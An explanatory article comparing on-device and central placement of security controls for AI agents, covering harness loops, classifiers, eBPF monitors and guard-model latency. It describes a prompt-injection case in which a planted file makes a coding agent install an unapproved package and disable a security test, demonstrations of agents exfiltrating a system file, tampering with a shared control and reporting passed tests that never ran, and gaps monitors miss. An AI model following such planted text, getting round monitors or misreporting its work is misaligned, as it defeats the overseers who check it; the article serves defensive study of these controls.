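# Where to place security controls for AI agents: on the device or in a central service

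## What does it mean to place a control on the device or in a central service?

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task in several steps by using software tools. Organisations that use agents need controls to monitor what the agents do and stop harmful actions. They can put a control on the device where the agent runs, such as a laptop, phone, robot or on-site server. Security engineers call this device the endpoint or the edge. Organisations can also put a control in a central service, a system away from the device that receives data from many agents. Several products of 2026 combine the two approaches but have a label that names only one, so a comparison has to start by defining both terms.

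### The loop of model call and tool call

The program that surrounds the model and runs its tools is called the harness. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness takes the user's request, adds standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends them to the model as a prompt. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request to act, such as reading a file, running a command or sending a message. For most tools, the harness carries out the request. It then appends the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model, which may request something else. The loop ends when the model returns an answer without a tool call. One user request may lead to hundreds of tool calls.

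The two halves of this loop can run on different machines. Codex executes its commands on the user's computer. The model is usually a hosted model, which runs on a provider's servers and which the harness reaches over a network. A local model runs on the endpoint, so its prompts and answers need not cross a network. The same harness can work with either kind. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes Codex as independent of any particular model, and Bolin explains that the address it sends prompts to is configurable.

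An agent that "runs on the laptop" may therefore run there only in part. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, says that when a local harness uses a hosted model, the prompts, the material the agent has looked up and its tool results may all travel to the provider. A harness can also run remotely, on servers elsewhere, and reach a company's systems through a connector that the company operates.

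### Where a control can sit on the loop

In an example adapted from OpenAI's guide, a developer asks a coding agent on a company laptop to fix a bug in a private code repository. The agent reads the source files, runs the tests and submits a draft pull request, which is a proposed change to the shared code. But one of the files contains planted text that tells the agent to install an unapproved software package and switch off a security test. Security engineers call this kind of attack prompt injection.

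The agent reads the file on the laptop, and the file's text becomes part of the next prompt. On its way to a hosted model, that prompt may pass through a gateway, a central service that carries agents' network traffic to models and tools. A program there can search the prompt for planted instructions or for passwords. The model provider can do the same on its own servers. In the design that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes, a server-side probe scans the results of tools and, when it finds something that looks like an injection, adds a warning before the model reads them. (Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent.)

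Suppose the model disregards the warning and requests the installation. The agent program can still block the request. In Claude Code, the harness can run small checks called hooks before a tool call, and a hook can deny the call. Anthropic lets administrators impose hooks that users cannot switch off. If no hook denies the call, the harness starts the command and the operating system executes it. At that level, a sandbox can confine the command to certain folders and network addresses, and a security sensor can record the process or kill it. How much a sandbox covers depends on who set it up. Bolin writes that Codex's sandbox applies only to Codex's own shell tool. Tools that the user adds through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside software, have to enforce their own limits.

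When the agent then sends its pull request, a gateway can stop it if the connection runs through one. The destination can stop it too, since a repository can refuse to merge a change that removes a security test. OpenAI advises companies to put controls as close as possible to the effect they limit, and a rule in the repository is about as close as they can get. Hours later, an analyst or another model can search the logs, together with those of other agents. Each of these positions misses some activity.

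### Five jobs that need not share a place

A control has to observe the action, decide whether to allow it, block it if necessary, store a record and learn from what happened. In the simplest case, one machine does nearly all of this. For example, a script on the laptop compares each command with a list of forbidden ones and blocks any match. Claude Code's auto mode, in which a model makes most of the approval decisions instead of the user, shows how widely these jobs can be spread across machines.

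The harness on the laptop observes the agent's actions and makes some of the decisions. In Anthropic's configuration, it first applies rules that deny an action or require asking the user. It then automatically allows read-only tools and edits to files inside the project folder. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier, a second model that judges the proposed action. When Anthropic described the design, the classifier was Sonnet 4.6, a hosted model. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations, which might persuade the classifier to allow the action, and tool results, which might contain planted text. The verdict goes back to the laptop, where the harness runs or blocks the action. After three denials in a row, or twenty in a session, the harness stops the model and asks the user.

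Claude Code writes every message, tool use and result to a plain text file on the laptop, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. Anthropic's engineers learn from mistakes centrally, by keeping a log of incidents in which agents overstepped and testing the classifier on such cases. They ship the same core instructions to every user. A software update can also change what runs on the device and what runs on the server. The classifier has run on the server by default since a version of 19 September 2026, according to *Claude Code Auto Mode*, a page by dsebastien on a personal site.

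In the example of the poisoned file, this division means the hosted classifier may check only one of the two actions. Installing the unapproved package takes a shell command, which the classifier checks. Switching off the security test may take only an edit inside the project folder. According to Anthropic, such edits go through without a classifier call because people can review them in version control, so catching this one would depend on the repository and its reviewers.

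### Before or after the action, and when no answer comes

An inline check, such as a hook or the auto mode classifier, must finish before the action goes ahead. A later review examines records after the action has happened. A security team can then still stop the agent, revoke its credentials and repair what it changed, but it cannot undo the leak of a secret that has left the company. OpenAI warns that stopping and revoking are separate operations, because a token that the agent has already passed to another service may stay valid after the agent stops, and work already under way may continue after someone revokes a credential. Arcjet, which sells checks that run inside application code, says in its guide *AI Agent Security Architecture* that a monitor that returns "deny" after the tool has run observes the action but does not prevent it.

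An inline check also needs a rule for when it gives no usable answer, for example because a server is down or a reply is unreadable. It can fail open, which lets the action through, or fail closed, which blocks it. Claude Code does both. A hook that relies on an MCP server lets execution continue if that server is not connected, according to Anthropic's reference. The classifier blocks the action after an error, a timeout or a garbled reply, according to *Inside Claude Code's YOLO Classifier*, finisky's unofficial reading of its code. A system can also fall back on a person. Anthropic's *Permission modes* explains that if Anthropic has temporarily turned auto mode off on its servers, a new session starts in manual mode and the user approves actions.

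Arcjet recommends deciding for each kind of action whether to fail open or closed: closed for payments, deletions and permission changes, and perhaps open for harmless reads. It also suggests a middle option, "fail restricted", in which the agent continues with read-only tools or a smaller budget. How much failing closed disrupts an agent also depends on where its model runs. If the model is hosted, the agent stops anyway when the laptop loses its connection, so a central check that fails closed adds little disruption. If the model is local, the same check would halt an agent that could have kept working.

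### Why the question became pressing in 2025 and 2026

Companies first used language models mostly as chat services, where the risk lay in what people typed and what the model returned. A gateway suited that traffic. Shrinivasan's *From LLM Proxies to Agentic Control Planes* traces how AI gateways began as simple relays that gave developers one interface to several model providers and tracked spending. Their makers added control over tools later, as agents gained access to business systems.

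Agents then arrived on employees' machines. OpenAI released the command-line version of Codex in April 2025. Anthropic says Claude Code can run any command that the user could run from the same terminal. It works with the developer's files and permissions, and its actions look like the developer's own to most other software. PPC Land's *Cloudflare Gateway blocks MCP calls that bypass approved portals* reports that connecting an agent to another tool server can take one line of configuration, and nobody needs to have approved that server.

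Most figures on the spread of AI agents come from companies that sell protection against them. CrowdStrike, which makes endpoint security software, claims to detect more than 1,800 distinct AI applications on its customers' devices, in nearly 160 million instances, but these applications are not necessarily agents. Palo Alto Networks claims in *Announcing the General Availability of Prisma AIRS AI Gateway* (2026) that MCP activity rose from 11 percent in late 2025 to 41.4 percent by mid-2026, but does not say what these are percentages of. Both claims suggest fast growth, but neither gives a usable count of agents.

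The original control on a coding agent was the user, who approved each risky step on the screen. Anthropic found that users accepted 93 percent of these prompts, and it worried that they had stopped reading them. In August 2026, it made a classifier that decides in the user's place the default on several plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*), and later versions use it by default in interactive terminal sessions generally. The user had to check steps inline on the device, but a classifier can run anywhere, so someone has to choose where to put it. In Anthropic's test, the classifier let through 17 percent of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped, and the company concedes that the change is arguably a step back for anyone who used to read every prompt with care.

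### The endpoint camp and the gateway camp

CrowdStrike has argued that the device is the natural place for control since at least March 2026, when Cyber Daily reported the claim in *CrowdStrike says the endpoint is the core of AI security* (2026). By September CrowdStrike (2026) was calling the endpoint "the only enforcement point with complete execution visibility". *Introducing Beacon* (justindsouza), the start-up Asymptote's announcement of its monitoring software, makes the case in more detail. It gives the example of a coding agent that is asked to update one test but also reads a file of secrets, edits the configuration of the production servers and runs a deployment command. All of this happens on the laptop, and whether it is alarming depends on what the developer asked for. An ordinary endpoint log would list the commands without the request, so Asymptote wants software on the device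 that links the two. Arcjet, which belongs to neither camp, supports the central premise, saying that when a coding agent runs a shell command or edits a file, only the model request passes through an AI gateway.

Gateway advocates argue from the needs of a large company, which uses several model providers and many agents, each with its own login method and log format. Shrinivasan, an engineer at the network company Cisco, argues that only a shared gateway gives such a company one policy and one audit trail, and calls it "the natural place to enforce policy". Palo Alto Networks, which sells such a gateway, adds that employees can keep the tools they like while a central team controls enforcement. Its gateway also replaces the providers' access keys with limited credentials for each user and team. Without a provider's key, an agent cannot easily bypass the gateway and call that provider directly,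 but the limited credentials do not restrict commands that run entirely on the laptop.

CrowdStrike's claim also needs qualifying, because a sensor on a laptop has complete visibility, at most, of what executes on that laptop, and an agent with a remote harness executes elsewhere. The company seems to accept this, since in the same announcement it promises a central AI gateway and describes sending agents' records to a central log system. The two camps' products are more alike than their slogans suggest, and each camp recommends the placement it already sells.

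In *Agent Endpoint Security and the Locality dichotomy*, greenabstracts objects to this mixture, looking at a group of heavily funded start-ups that promise to analyse an agent's intent on the endpoint. If the judging model runs on the laptop, the product is not lightweight, because somebody must install and maintain a model on every machine. If the model runs in the cloud, the product is not really endpoint security, and companies already have gateways for that. greenabstracts acknowledges working from marketing pages because the start-ups had published no technical documents, so the objection is a question for them to answer rather than a finding about how their products work.

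The objection's second half overlooks that a product that observes and blocks on the laptop but decides in the cloud can stop a local command that would never have crossed a gateway, as auto mode does. But the objection is right that such a product takes on drawbacks of the cloud. It needs a connection, waits for an answer, and sends some account of the developer's work to somebody else's servers. Even a product that decides on the device may send data out by other routes. In TechRadar's *Agentic AI is reaching the desktop. Is your security strategy ready?*, a director at the computer maker Dell lists telemetry (the activity records that a device sends elsewhere), synchronisation and remote management among these routes.

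## What can a monitor see from each position?

A coding agent that follows the instruction in the poisoned file leaves traces in up to four places: the agent program, the laptop's operating system, any gateway between the laptop and the model provider, and the provider's servers. The agent program logs one installation command and its output. The operating system handles a burst of processes and file writes, while the gateway and the provider handle the model output that contains the command.

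### The agent program and the operating system

The harness handles every prompt, tool call and tool result in the loop, so its record is closest to the task. Niemi, writing for the search company Elastic, lists the events that Claude Code can export: the user's prompt, each request to the model, each approval and whether a person gave it, and each tool's success or failure. Every event carries a session identifier, so an analyst can trace a command back to the request behind it. The export is optional and by default omits prompt text and tool arguments. Claude Code keeps a much fuller transcript on the laptop.

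The harness does not record what happens inside a tool. When an agent installs software, for example, the harness logs only the installation command and its output. Installers often run their own scripts, and if one of these reads a password file and prints nothing, the read does not appear in the log. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the basic flaw of application logs, because a single shell command can bypass them.

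The kernel, the core of the operating system, starts processes, opens files and makes connections for all other software, including those scripts. A sensor at that level can record which process opened the password file and which address it then contacted. But a process number doesn't identify who wanted the work done. Wong and Chen (2026) note in *ExecWeave* that a sub-agent, which does part of the main agent's task, may share the main agent's process. The prompt that would explain the work usually leaves the machine encrypted. If the agent calls a tool on a remote server, the sensor records the connection but not the server's work.

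### The gateway and the model provider

A gateway that carries the model traffic can read the conversation so far, including file contents and command output, because each request repeats it. Singlemann (2026), in *Observability Requires Proximity*, argues that no remote tool can reconstruct what an agent does on a device. His company, Origin, sells a sensor for the device. Local actions need not produce network traffic of their own, as he says, but their results normally go into the next request to the model. He therefore overstates his case when he claims that the events after a model's response produce no further requests to the model. The gateway misses whatever the results leave out, such as the installer's silent read of the password file.

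Many tools run on the laptop and exchange data with the agent there. Netskope, which sells a gateway, counted a 375 percent rise in MCP transactions over ten weeks of 2026. It adds that the count covers only servers on the internet, so it can't show whether use of MCP servers on employees' own machines grew faster or slower.

The provider of a hosted model receives the same prompts and tool results. It also generates the model's reasoning on its servers, though the customer may get only a summary, and it handles many customers' accounts. The provider has no direct evidence that the harness carried out a tool call, and no data on requests to a competitor's model.

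Customers' access to this information changes quickly. Singlemann, citing the security company Harmonic, wrote in May 2026 that agent activity was missing from audit logs, data exports and the compliance interface. Anthropic's help page now lists Claude Code and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, among the products that the Compliance API covers. According to the same page, the separate event export includes only metadata for Cowork sessions that start on the web or in the mobile app.

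The table covers a setup where the model is hosted and the harness runs on the laptop. It shows what a monitor could see from each position, though a particular product may record less.

| | Agent program | Operating system | Gateway | Model provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Yes | Only with probes that read it outside encryption | Yes, if model traffic passes through | Yes, for its own models |
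| Reasoning | The text the provider returns | The same text, with the same probes | The text the provider returns | Full text |
| Tool arguments | Yes | Command lines of programs that start | Yes, in the model's response | Yes |
| File access | Through the agent's own tools | Most access, including by child processes | Only contents that enter a prompt | Only contents that enter a prompt |
| Child processes | The first command and its output | Yes, if the sensor follows all descendants | Only reported output | Only reported output |
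| Network traffic | Requests through the agent's tools | Process and destination of each connection | Whatever passes through it | Requests to its own service |
| Activity in other accounts | No | Other users of the same device | Accounts behind the gateway | All accounts with that provider |

### What the agent reported and what the machine did

Wong and Chen distinguish two kinds of evidence that are easy to confuse when viewing logs. An agent's log contains what software reported, so a tool call recorded there does not prove that the command ran. An operating system's log contains what the machine observed, such as a network connection, but it does not identify the request that led to that connection.

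The security company Sysdig, which sells kernel monitoring, finds that the kernel records about seven processes for every action in an agent's log, according to Help Net Security's *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents*. Sysdig calls the figure an early insight and gives no sample size. An ordinary test run starts a shell, a language runtime and several helpers, so the extra processes aren't necessarily hidden or suspicious. Still, the ratio suggests that someone who reviews only the agent's log has to take much of the agent's work on trust.

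*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of record on the same task. An agent started a script that wrote a temporary file and renamed it. A separate program on the same machine, which the agent had not started, later read that file and wrote to its own log. Langfuse, a tool that records events inside agent applications, captured the prompts and model calls but did not record what later happened to the file. Agent-Warden, which works from the kernel, marks the agent's process and passes the mark to any process the agent starts, any file a marked process writes and any process that reads such a file. It reconstructed the whole chain in every run (30 for each of its two versions on each of two machines), but it did not record the prompt.

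Cui and colleagues wrote the scenario to exercise exactly these rules, so the perfect score confirms that the software works as designed but does not measure the detection rate for real agents. The rules also create false links, which an investigator would have to sort out by hand. For example, when a marked process ends, its parent receives the mark even if the parent used nothing the child produced.

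### Joining the two records with eBPF

Both Agent-Warden and AgentSight use eBPF (extended Berkeley Packet Filter), which lets an administrator load small programs into the Linux kernel. Each program runs when a chosen event occurs, such as a process starting. Before loading a program, the kernel checks it and rejects it if it might run forever or access memory it should not.

AgentSight tries to recover the agent's purpose as well as its actions. One set of probes attaches to the functions that programs use to encrypt and decrypt network traffic, and copies the model's prompts and responses while they are unencrypted. Another set records processes, file access and connections. A filter in the kernel keeps only events from the agent's process and its descendants.

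The software then links responses to actions by checking whether the acting process descends from the agent, whether the action came within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after a response, and whether a filename, address or command in the response reappears in the action. A second language model evaluates whether the actions in the linked record fit the task.

In the main test, Zheng and colleagues asked a coding agent to download and build a software project whose documentation led to a web page with a hidden instruction. The agent followed the instruction and sent a system file to an outside server. AgentSight collected 521 events and merged them into 37, and the second model rated the sequence a likely attack because it did not fit the stated goal. In two other cases, AgentSight revealed that an agent kept repeating a failing web search and that six coding agents working as a team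 delayed each other by locking files. All three cases are demonstrations, and Zheng and colleagues did not run the detector on a large set of harmless sessions, so its false-positive rate is unknown.

The AgentSight paper also reports timings for Claude Code on three tasks, with three runs each with and without AgentSight. Exploring a code repository took 132.3 seconds with AgentSight and 128.0 without it, writing code took 23.6 and 22.5, and compiling took 92.7 and 92.4. The average slowdown was 2.9 percent, and the largest was 4.9 percent, for writing code. A hosted model's response time varies from run to run, and three runs are too few to distinguish a one-second slowdown from that variation.

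### What system-level monitors miss, and what they cost

A monitor that takes periodic snapshots of the running processes can miss short ones. If a process lasts *L* milliseconds and the monitor takes a snapshot every *I* milliseconds, the chance of catching it is roughly *L*/*I*, up to a maximum of one. Wong and Chen measured this with ExecWeave's portable collector, which uses snapshots so that it can run on Windows and macOS as well as Linux. With a snapshot every 20 milliseconds, the collector caught processes lasting about 16 milliseconds in 18 of 30 runs, where the formula predicts about 24. With a snapshot every 500 milliseconds, it caught them in none of 30 runs, where the formula predicts about 1. At the 500-millisecond interval, it caught processes lasting about 263 milliseconds in 13 of 30 runs, where the formula predicts about 16.

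Missing a process can also lead a monitor to attribute a command to the wrong one. ExecWeave links a command to a process only if exactly one process fits. But when Wong and Chen removed the true process from the data and left a similar one, the software could link the command to that one instead. They therefore label such links as inferences.

An eBPF program that runs at every process start avoids the gaps between snapshots, but it records only the events its developers chose. Agent-Warden does not record network connections, and it misses file access through memory mapping or through io_uring, a Linux interface for queued file operations. The monitor must also know which processes belong to the agent. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) used eBPF to establish whether attacks on agents had succeeded. Its monitoring had to extend to child processes and to commands for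 Docker, which starts programs in isolated containers through a background service.

Reported slowdowns vary widely. Agent-Warden slowed a synthetic load of process and file operations by 0.2 to 3.5 percent, while ExecWeave's portable collector slowed its three test loads by 62 to 409 percent. These figures can't be used to rank the two, because they use different techniques and loads. ExecWeave's worst result came from a job that normally takes 0.09 seconds, where start-up time has a large effect, but even a job of about four seconds took 62 percent longer. AgentSight's percentages look small partly because two of its three tasks spent much of their time waiting for a hosted model. All three teams measured on Linux, but many of the laptops that run coding agents use Windows or macOS.

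Some rules cannot be checked from system events. *ActPlane* (2026) describes an eBPF tool that blocks actions as well as recording them, adding 1.9 to 8.4 percent to running time. The tool is designed for the 45 percent of policies in the paper's dataset that concern single events or sequences of events. The paper leaves rules about content, such as what the agent's code may contain, to programs that analyse the code itself.

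### Local models

When an agent runs on a local model, no provider receives the prompts, and a gateway handles only what leaves the machine. In *Why Local AI Agents Are Creating a New Governance Blind Spot* (Underhill, 2026), a product chief at the security company Arms Cyber says such models can operate without network traffic, API calls or login events. That is true of the model, but the agent may still fetch web pages or call remote tools, and a gateway can then record the request without the prompt that led to it.

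Netskope recommends a gateway for all AI interactions, including those with local infrastructure. This works if a team shares a model on an office server and its agents connect through the gateway. If the agent and the model run on the same laptop, software on the laptop would first have to redirect the prompts to the gateway, so the gateway would depend on a control on the device.

A monitor on the device loses much less. In a single test on one machine, Wong and Chen ran a group of agents on a small model under Ollama, a popular program for running models locally. The agent framework supplied records of four requests and four responses, and the collector independently observed the connection to Ollama. AgentSight's published method would need an additional probe here, because it reads model traffic at the encryption functions and Ollama's standard interface does not encrypt its traffic.

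In a report on a subset of its customers, with data to July 2026, Netskope found that 41 percent of organisations used Ollama, a program for running models locally. A year earlier, Netskope found that 34 percent used any program of this type, and a copy of the announcement from the technology reseller WWT gives 33 percent for Ollama alone. The two samples may differ. An organisation also counts as a user even if only one employee tries the program once, and the figures don't show how many local models drive agents.

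Internet scans over 293 days found 175,108 Ollama hosts in 130 countries, according to *Silent Brothers*, a joint study by SentinelLABS and the scanning company Censys, reported by The Hacker News (2026). More than 48 percent of the hosts advertised that their models could call tools. Agents need this capability, but its presence does not prove that a host was running one.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, scanned daily for the year to February 2026 and found 152,137 exposed addresses in total. On the last day 16,059 responded, up 53.3 percent from the first day, and about a quarter of all the addresses appeared on only one day. Neither study can estimate how many local models exist, because by default Ollama accepts connections only from the machine it runs on. Scanners find installations that someone has opened to the internet, but miss a default installation on an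 employee's laptop.

### Whether the agent can reach its monitor

A monitor on the device can see the fullest record of local actions, but the agent runs there too. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's command-line program produces its own telemetry, sends it directly to the customer's collector and takes its settings from its environment. Singlemann classes this telemetry as provider-side, but it comes from the endpoint, and the program being monitored produces it. An agent running with the user's permissions may also be able to change the transcript on the laptop.

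Jozu, which sells isolated environments for agents, claims that an agent in an early test interfered with a control that shared its environment, according to Help Net Security's *Jozu Agent Guard targets AI agents that evade controls*. Few research tools protect against this yet. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) found that the descriptions of the tracing systems it reviewed do not show that anyone would notice tampering. ExecWeave keeps a list of checksums that can reveal changes to its logs, but Wong and Chen concede that this does not protect against an attacker who can write to both the logs and the list.

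An organisation can better separate the monitor from the agent by running the monitor under an administrator's account and the agent under an ordinary one, or by placing the monitor in the kernel. According to Cui and colleagues, the kernel option assumes that the kernel is sound, the program that loads the monitor is trustworthy, and the agent has not gained kernel privileges. These assumptions are less likely to hold on a laptop whose owner works with administrator rights, because the agent may inherit those rights. Sysdig's claim that a rogue agent cannot tamper with Sysdig's kernel-level record presumably depends on similar assumptions.

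An agent is less able to interfere with a gateway or a provider's server, since it normally has no rights to administer either. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) assumes that the agent framework may itself be compromised, because it processes untrusted text. The specification calls for a tamper-evident record of each action, its context and the decision on it. It allows the control to be placed in a gateway, the application's code, the kernel or a vendor's integration.

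Storing a record off the device protects it from alteration but doesn't make it accurate. If a compromised harness sends the provider a false tool result, the provider will store the false result. A kernel sensor observes activity on the device directly, and if it sends its records off the device immediately, the agent can't erase those copies. An agent that gained control of the sensor could still stop later records, but the central service could raise an alarm when the records stop.

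Sysdig's technology chief, Loris Degioanni, proposes treating any disagreement between an agent's account and its actions as a detection. If the agent reports that all tests passed but the kernel recorded no test process, someone should investigate. The comparison requires a sensor that records every process start, because a snapshot monitor can miss a short test run.

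## How much delay does each placement add, and when does it matter?

A monitor on a separate server is harder for the agent to tamper with, but an inline check there has to cross a network and come back before the agent can act. When the harness runs its checks one after another, the delay is:

added delay per task = number of checks × (network round trip + waiting in the queue + time to judge)

The network round trip is the time the request takes to reach the judge plus the time the verdict takes to return. The queue is the wait while the judge handles other agents' requests.

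A judge on the laptop avoids a network round trip and doesn't wait behind requests from other people's agents, but it has to use the laptop's processor, which may make judging slower. A remote judge can run on faster hardware but adds a round trip. A control already on the traffic's path avoids most of that network delay. For example, when a gateway checks a model's response on its way to the laptop, the check adds judging and queueing time but little network delay, because the response had to cross the network anyway.

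### Typical checks and slow ones

The formula gives an average, which doesn't show the slow checks that people notice. Half of all checks take less than the median time. P90 is the time within which 90 percent of checks finish, and P99 is the same for 99 percent. Engineers call the slow end of the range the tail.

Agents encounter very slow checks more often than chat users do, because one task can need many checks. If each check independently has a 1 percent chance of exceeding the P99 time, a task with *n* checks has a 1 − 0.99<sup>*n*</sup> chance of including at least one that slow, which is about 4 percent for four checks and 63 percent for a hundred. In practice, slow checks cluster when the server is busy, so some tasks will have several and many will have none.

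Queues are one reason for the clustering. In the simplest textbook model, with one server and random arrivals, the average wait equals the average judging time multiplied by *u*/(1 − *u*), where *u* is the share of time the server is busy. The average wait is therefore one judging time when the server is busy half the time, and nine when it is busy 90 percent of the time. Servers that run language models handle many requests at once and don't follow this formula exactly, but they also slow down as they get busier.

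### The judge usually costs more than the distance

In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) timed a guard model of the same name on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks such as managing e-mail, banking and booking travel. Some of the tasks contain planted instructions. The model has four billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and it checked every tool call before it ran. A check took 599.9 milliseconds on average and a task needed 4.22 checks, so the guard added 2.53 seconds per task. This was 7.24 percent of the total time, which implies that a whole task took about 35 seconds.

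The guard that added those 2.5 seconds cut the share of successful attacks from 25.1 to 1.2 percent, and the agent completed slightly more of its ordinary tasks than it did without a guard. On AgentDyn, a benchmark with longer and less predictable tasks, the guard cut successful attacks from 21.2 to 9.3 percent, but the share of tasks completed also fell from 73.3 to 66.7 percent.

A less accurate guard can add delay by causing more checks as well as by taking longer on each one. ShieldAgent-THU, one of the rival guards in the test, took 896.3 milliseconds per check and needed 5.86 checks per task, for a total of 5.25 seconds per task. The agent and the tasks were the same for every guard. A likely reason for the extra checks is that the harness reports each block to the agent and lets it try another action, which then needs its own check. In a separate test on recorded actions, ShieldAgent-THU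 flagged more than half of the safe ones.

The table compares StepGuard with a small classifier that takes 39 milliseconds per check, first running beside the agent and then running remotely with an assumed 50-millisecond round trip. It excludes queueing time. The last two columns apply the same times to a longer task with a hundred checks.

| Judge | 4.22 checks, no network | 4.22 checks, 50 ms round trip | 100 checks, no network | 100 checks, 50 ms round trip |
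|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small classifier (39 ms) | 0.16 s | 0.38 s | 3.9 s | 8.9 s |
| StepGuard (599.9 ms) | 2.53 s | 2.74 s | 60.0 s | 65.0 s |

In the short task, replacing the classifier with StepGuard adds 2.37 seconds, while moving either judge to the remote server adds only 0.21 seconds. For an organisation worried about delay, the choice of judge therefore matters more than the distance. Distance matters mainly when the judge is fast, because the same 0.21 seconds more than doubles the classifier's delay but adds only about 8 percent to StepGuard's.

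The same calculation can favour the central service. If a laptop took 10 percent longer than the server to run StepGuard, running each check on the laptop would add 60 milliseconds of processing time and save only 50 milliseconds of network delay. Most laptops would be more than 10 percent slower than a server built for running models, so for a judge of this size the remote check will often be quicker, as long as the queue is short.

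### Why some judges are slow

A language model reads its input and then writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. StepGuard writes an average of 195.5 tokens per check because it is designed to give a short analysis before its verdict.

*AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), a paper from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, reports separate timings for the two phases, which show how much delay the writing adds. The smallest AgentDoG guard tested has 0.8 billion parameters. On ClawSafety, a set of 16 test cases about harmful financial operations, it took 0.18 seconds to produce its first token and about 0.015 seconds for each later one. It wrote 366.5 tokens on average, which works out at 5.6 seconds per check. Llama Guard 3, an older guard with ten times as many parameters, wrote about three tokens and took about 0.1 seconds.

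On those 16 cases, each guard left four harmful replies. In a larger set of attempts to extract the agent's hidden instructions, 109 of 260 replies were harmful without a guard. Llama Guard 3 left all 109, while the small AgentDoG guard left 76. So the written analysis may be worth the time for some threats but not for others.

*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard for customer-facing agents at the ride-hailing company Uber. The guard compares each message with a list of things the agent is supposed to do, then outputs a single token meaning allow or block. About 93 percent of its input is the same for every request, so the server saves the result of processing that part and reuses it. The model has 30 billion parameters but uses only about three billion for any one token. In Uber's comparison, its median response time was 95 milliseconds, against 170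 for an eight-billion-parameter model that uses all of its parameters for every token.

The fastest model in that comparison had three billion parameters and took 81 milliseconds. It would have saved Uber 14 milliseconds, but it approved only 49 to 67 percent of legitimate requests.

Uber then tested its chosen guard model on newer serving software with a single accelerator, a chip built for AI workloads. Between 5 and 50 requests a second, the median delay was 19 to 25 milliseconds and P90 was 57 to 61, within Uber's target of less than 100. P99 rose from 77 to 104 milliseconds and crossed 100 at 30 requests a second. At 50 requests a second, the slowest 1 percent of checks took more than four times as long as the median, even though the accelerator was never more than 65 percent busy.

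These figures exclude delays from the network and the rest of the application. Uber also tried closed models from outside providers, but network and serving overhead kept them from consistently staying under 100 milliseconds. It now runs the guard on its own servers and sends each request to a machine in the same region. The guard is a central service in that many agents share it, but those agents also run on servers, close to the guard. A company whose agents run on laptops around the world would have to add the time for a longer network trip.

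An AgentDojo task needs a check about every eight seconds, so one such accelerator, at 30 checks a second, could serve roughly 250 agents at once if their checks took as little computation as Uber's. They would probably take more, because Uber's guard reads only the customer's message and the agent's final reply, while a judge of tool calls has to read a history that grows with every step.

These timings come from different hardware, prompts and serving software, so they can't be used to rank the guards. StepGuard and the larger AgentDoG guard both have about four billion parameters, yet StepGuard needed about 3 milliseconds per token, including the time to read its input, and AgentDoG needed about 21. Differences in equipment and serving probably explain most of that gap. Uber first measured 95 milliseconds and later 19 to 25 for the same model. The company credits its new serving design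 with a saving of about 30 percent, which accounts for only part of the difference.

### From coding agents to robots

Whether a delay matters depends on who is waiting for the agent. A developer who has given a coding agent a task of several minutes will hardly notice another 2.5 seconds, and nobody is waiting if the agent works overnight. A customer in a chat window would notice a shorter delay. Uber therefore sets the guard's time budget as a fixed fraction of the whole application's response time. This budget shrinks as agents get faster. A guard that takes 7 percent of a task's time today would take about 13 percent if everything else ran twice as fast.

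Robots have the least time to spare. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared six guards on an agent that carries out household instructions in a simulator. It measured how long each guard took on safe tasks, excluding the time for planning and simulation.

AgentSpec, which only matches actions against written rules, took almost no time. Llama Guard 3 Vision and EMBGuard, which each make a single call to a specially trained model, took between 0.12 and 0.60 seconds per task. RoboGuard has a language model adapt its safety rules to each scene and took 7.59 seconds. MADRA, in which several models debate the instruction, took 9.72 seconds. RoboSafe has a language model reason about every movement before the agent makes it and took 22.81 seconds.

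Longer delays improved protection only in some cases. Without a guard, 48 percent of the attacks led to the harmful outcome in the simulator. AgentSpec reduced this to 36 percent, the text-only versions of the two single-model guards to about 20 percent, and RoboSafe to 6 percent. But RoboSafe also blocked 91 percent of the safe instructions, which makes the agent useless. RoboGuard took at least twelve times as long as the single-model guards and stopped slightly fewer attacks than the text-only versions of those guards. For this agent, the first half-second of delay seems to be the most useful.

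Total running time can make a guard that blocks too much look fast, because a blocked task ends early. With one version of EMBGuard, the average safe task finished 4 percent sooner than with no guard. Buyers who compare guards by total running time also need to know how many tasks the agent completed with each one.

Suppose a robot has 100 milliseconds for each decision and its guard runs on a server with a round trip of 50 milliseconds. If the guard were as fast as Uber's, the total delay would be about 70 to 75 milliseconds at the median, which is within the limit, but 107 to 111 at P90. More than one decision in ten would come too late. At ten decisions a second, that means at least one late decision every second on average.

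A lost connection would be worse than a slow one. If the check fails open, the robot continues without supervision. If it fails closed, the robot stops, which can be dangerous for a vehicle in traffic or an arm holding a heavy load. The check on each movement therefore belongs on the robot, together with a rule for stopping safely. A remote judge can still examine the plan before the robot moves, when a second's delay does no harm and the robot can stay where it is if no answer comes.

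### Ways to save time

The simplest way to reduce the delay is to check fewer actions, as Claude Code's auto mode does. If half of the 4.22 actions in an AgentDojo task needed no check, StepGuard would add about 1.3 seconds instead of 2.5. This works only if the list of harmless actions is correct, and auto mode's list can let through the edit that switches off the security test in the poisoned-file example. A system can also have a fast judge check every action and send only the doubtful ones to a larger judge.

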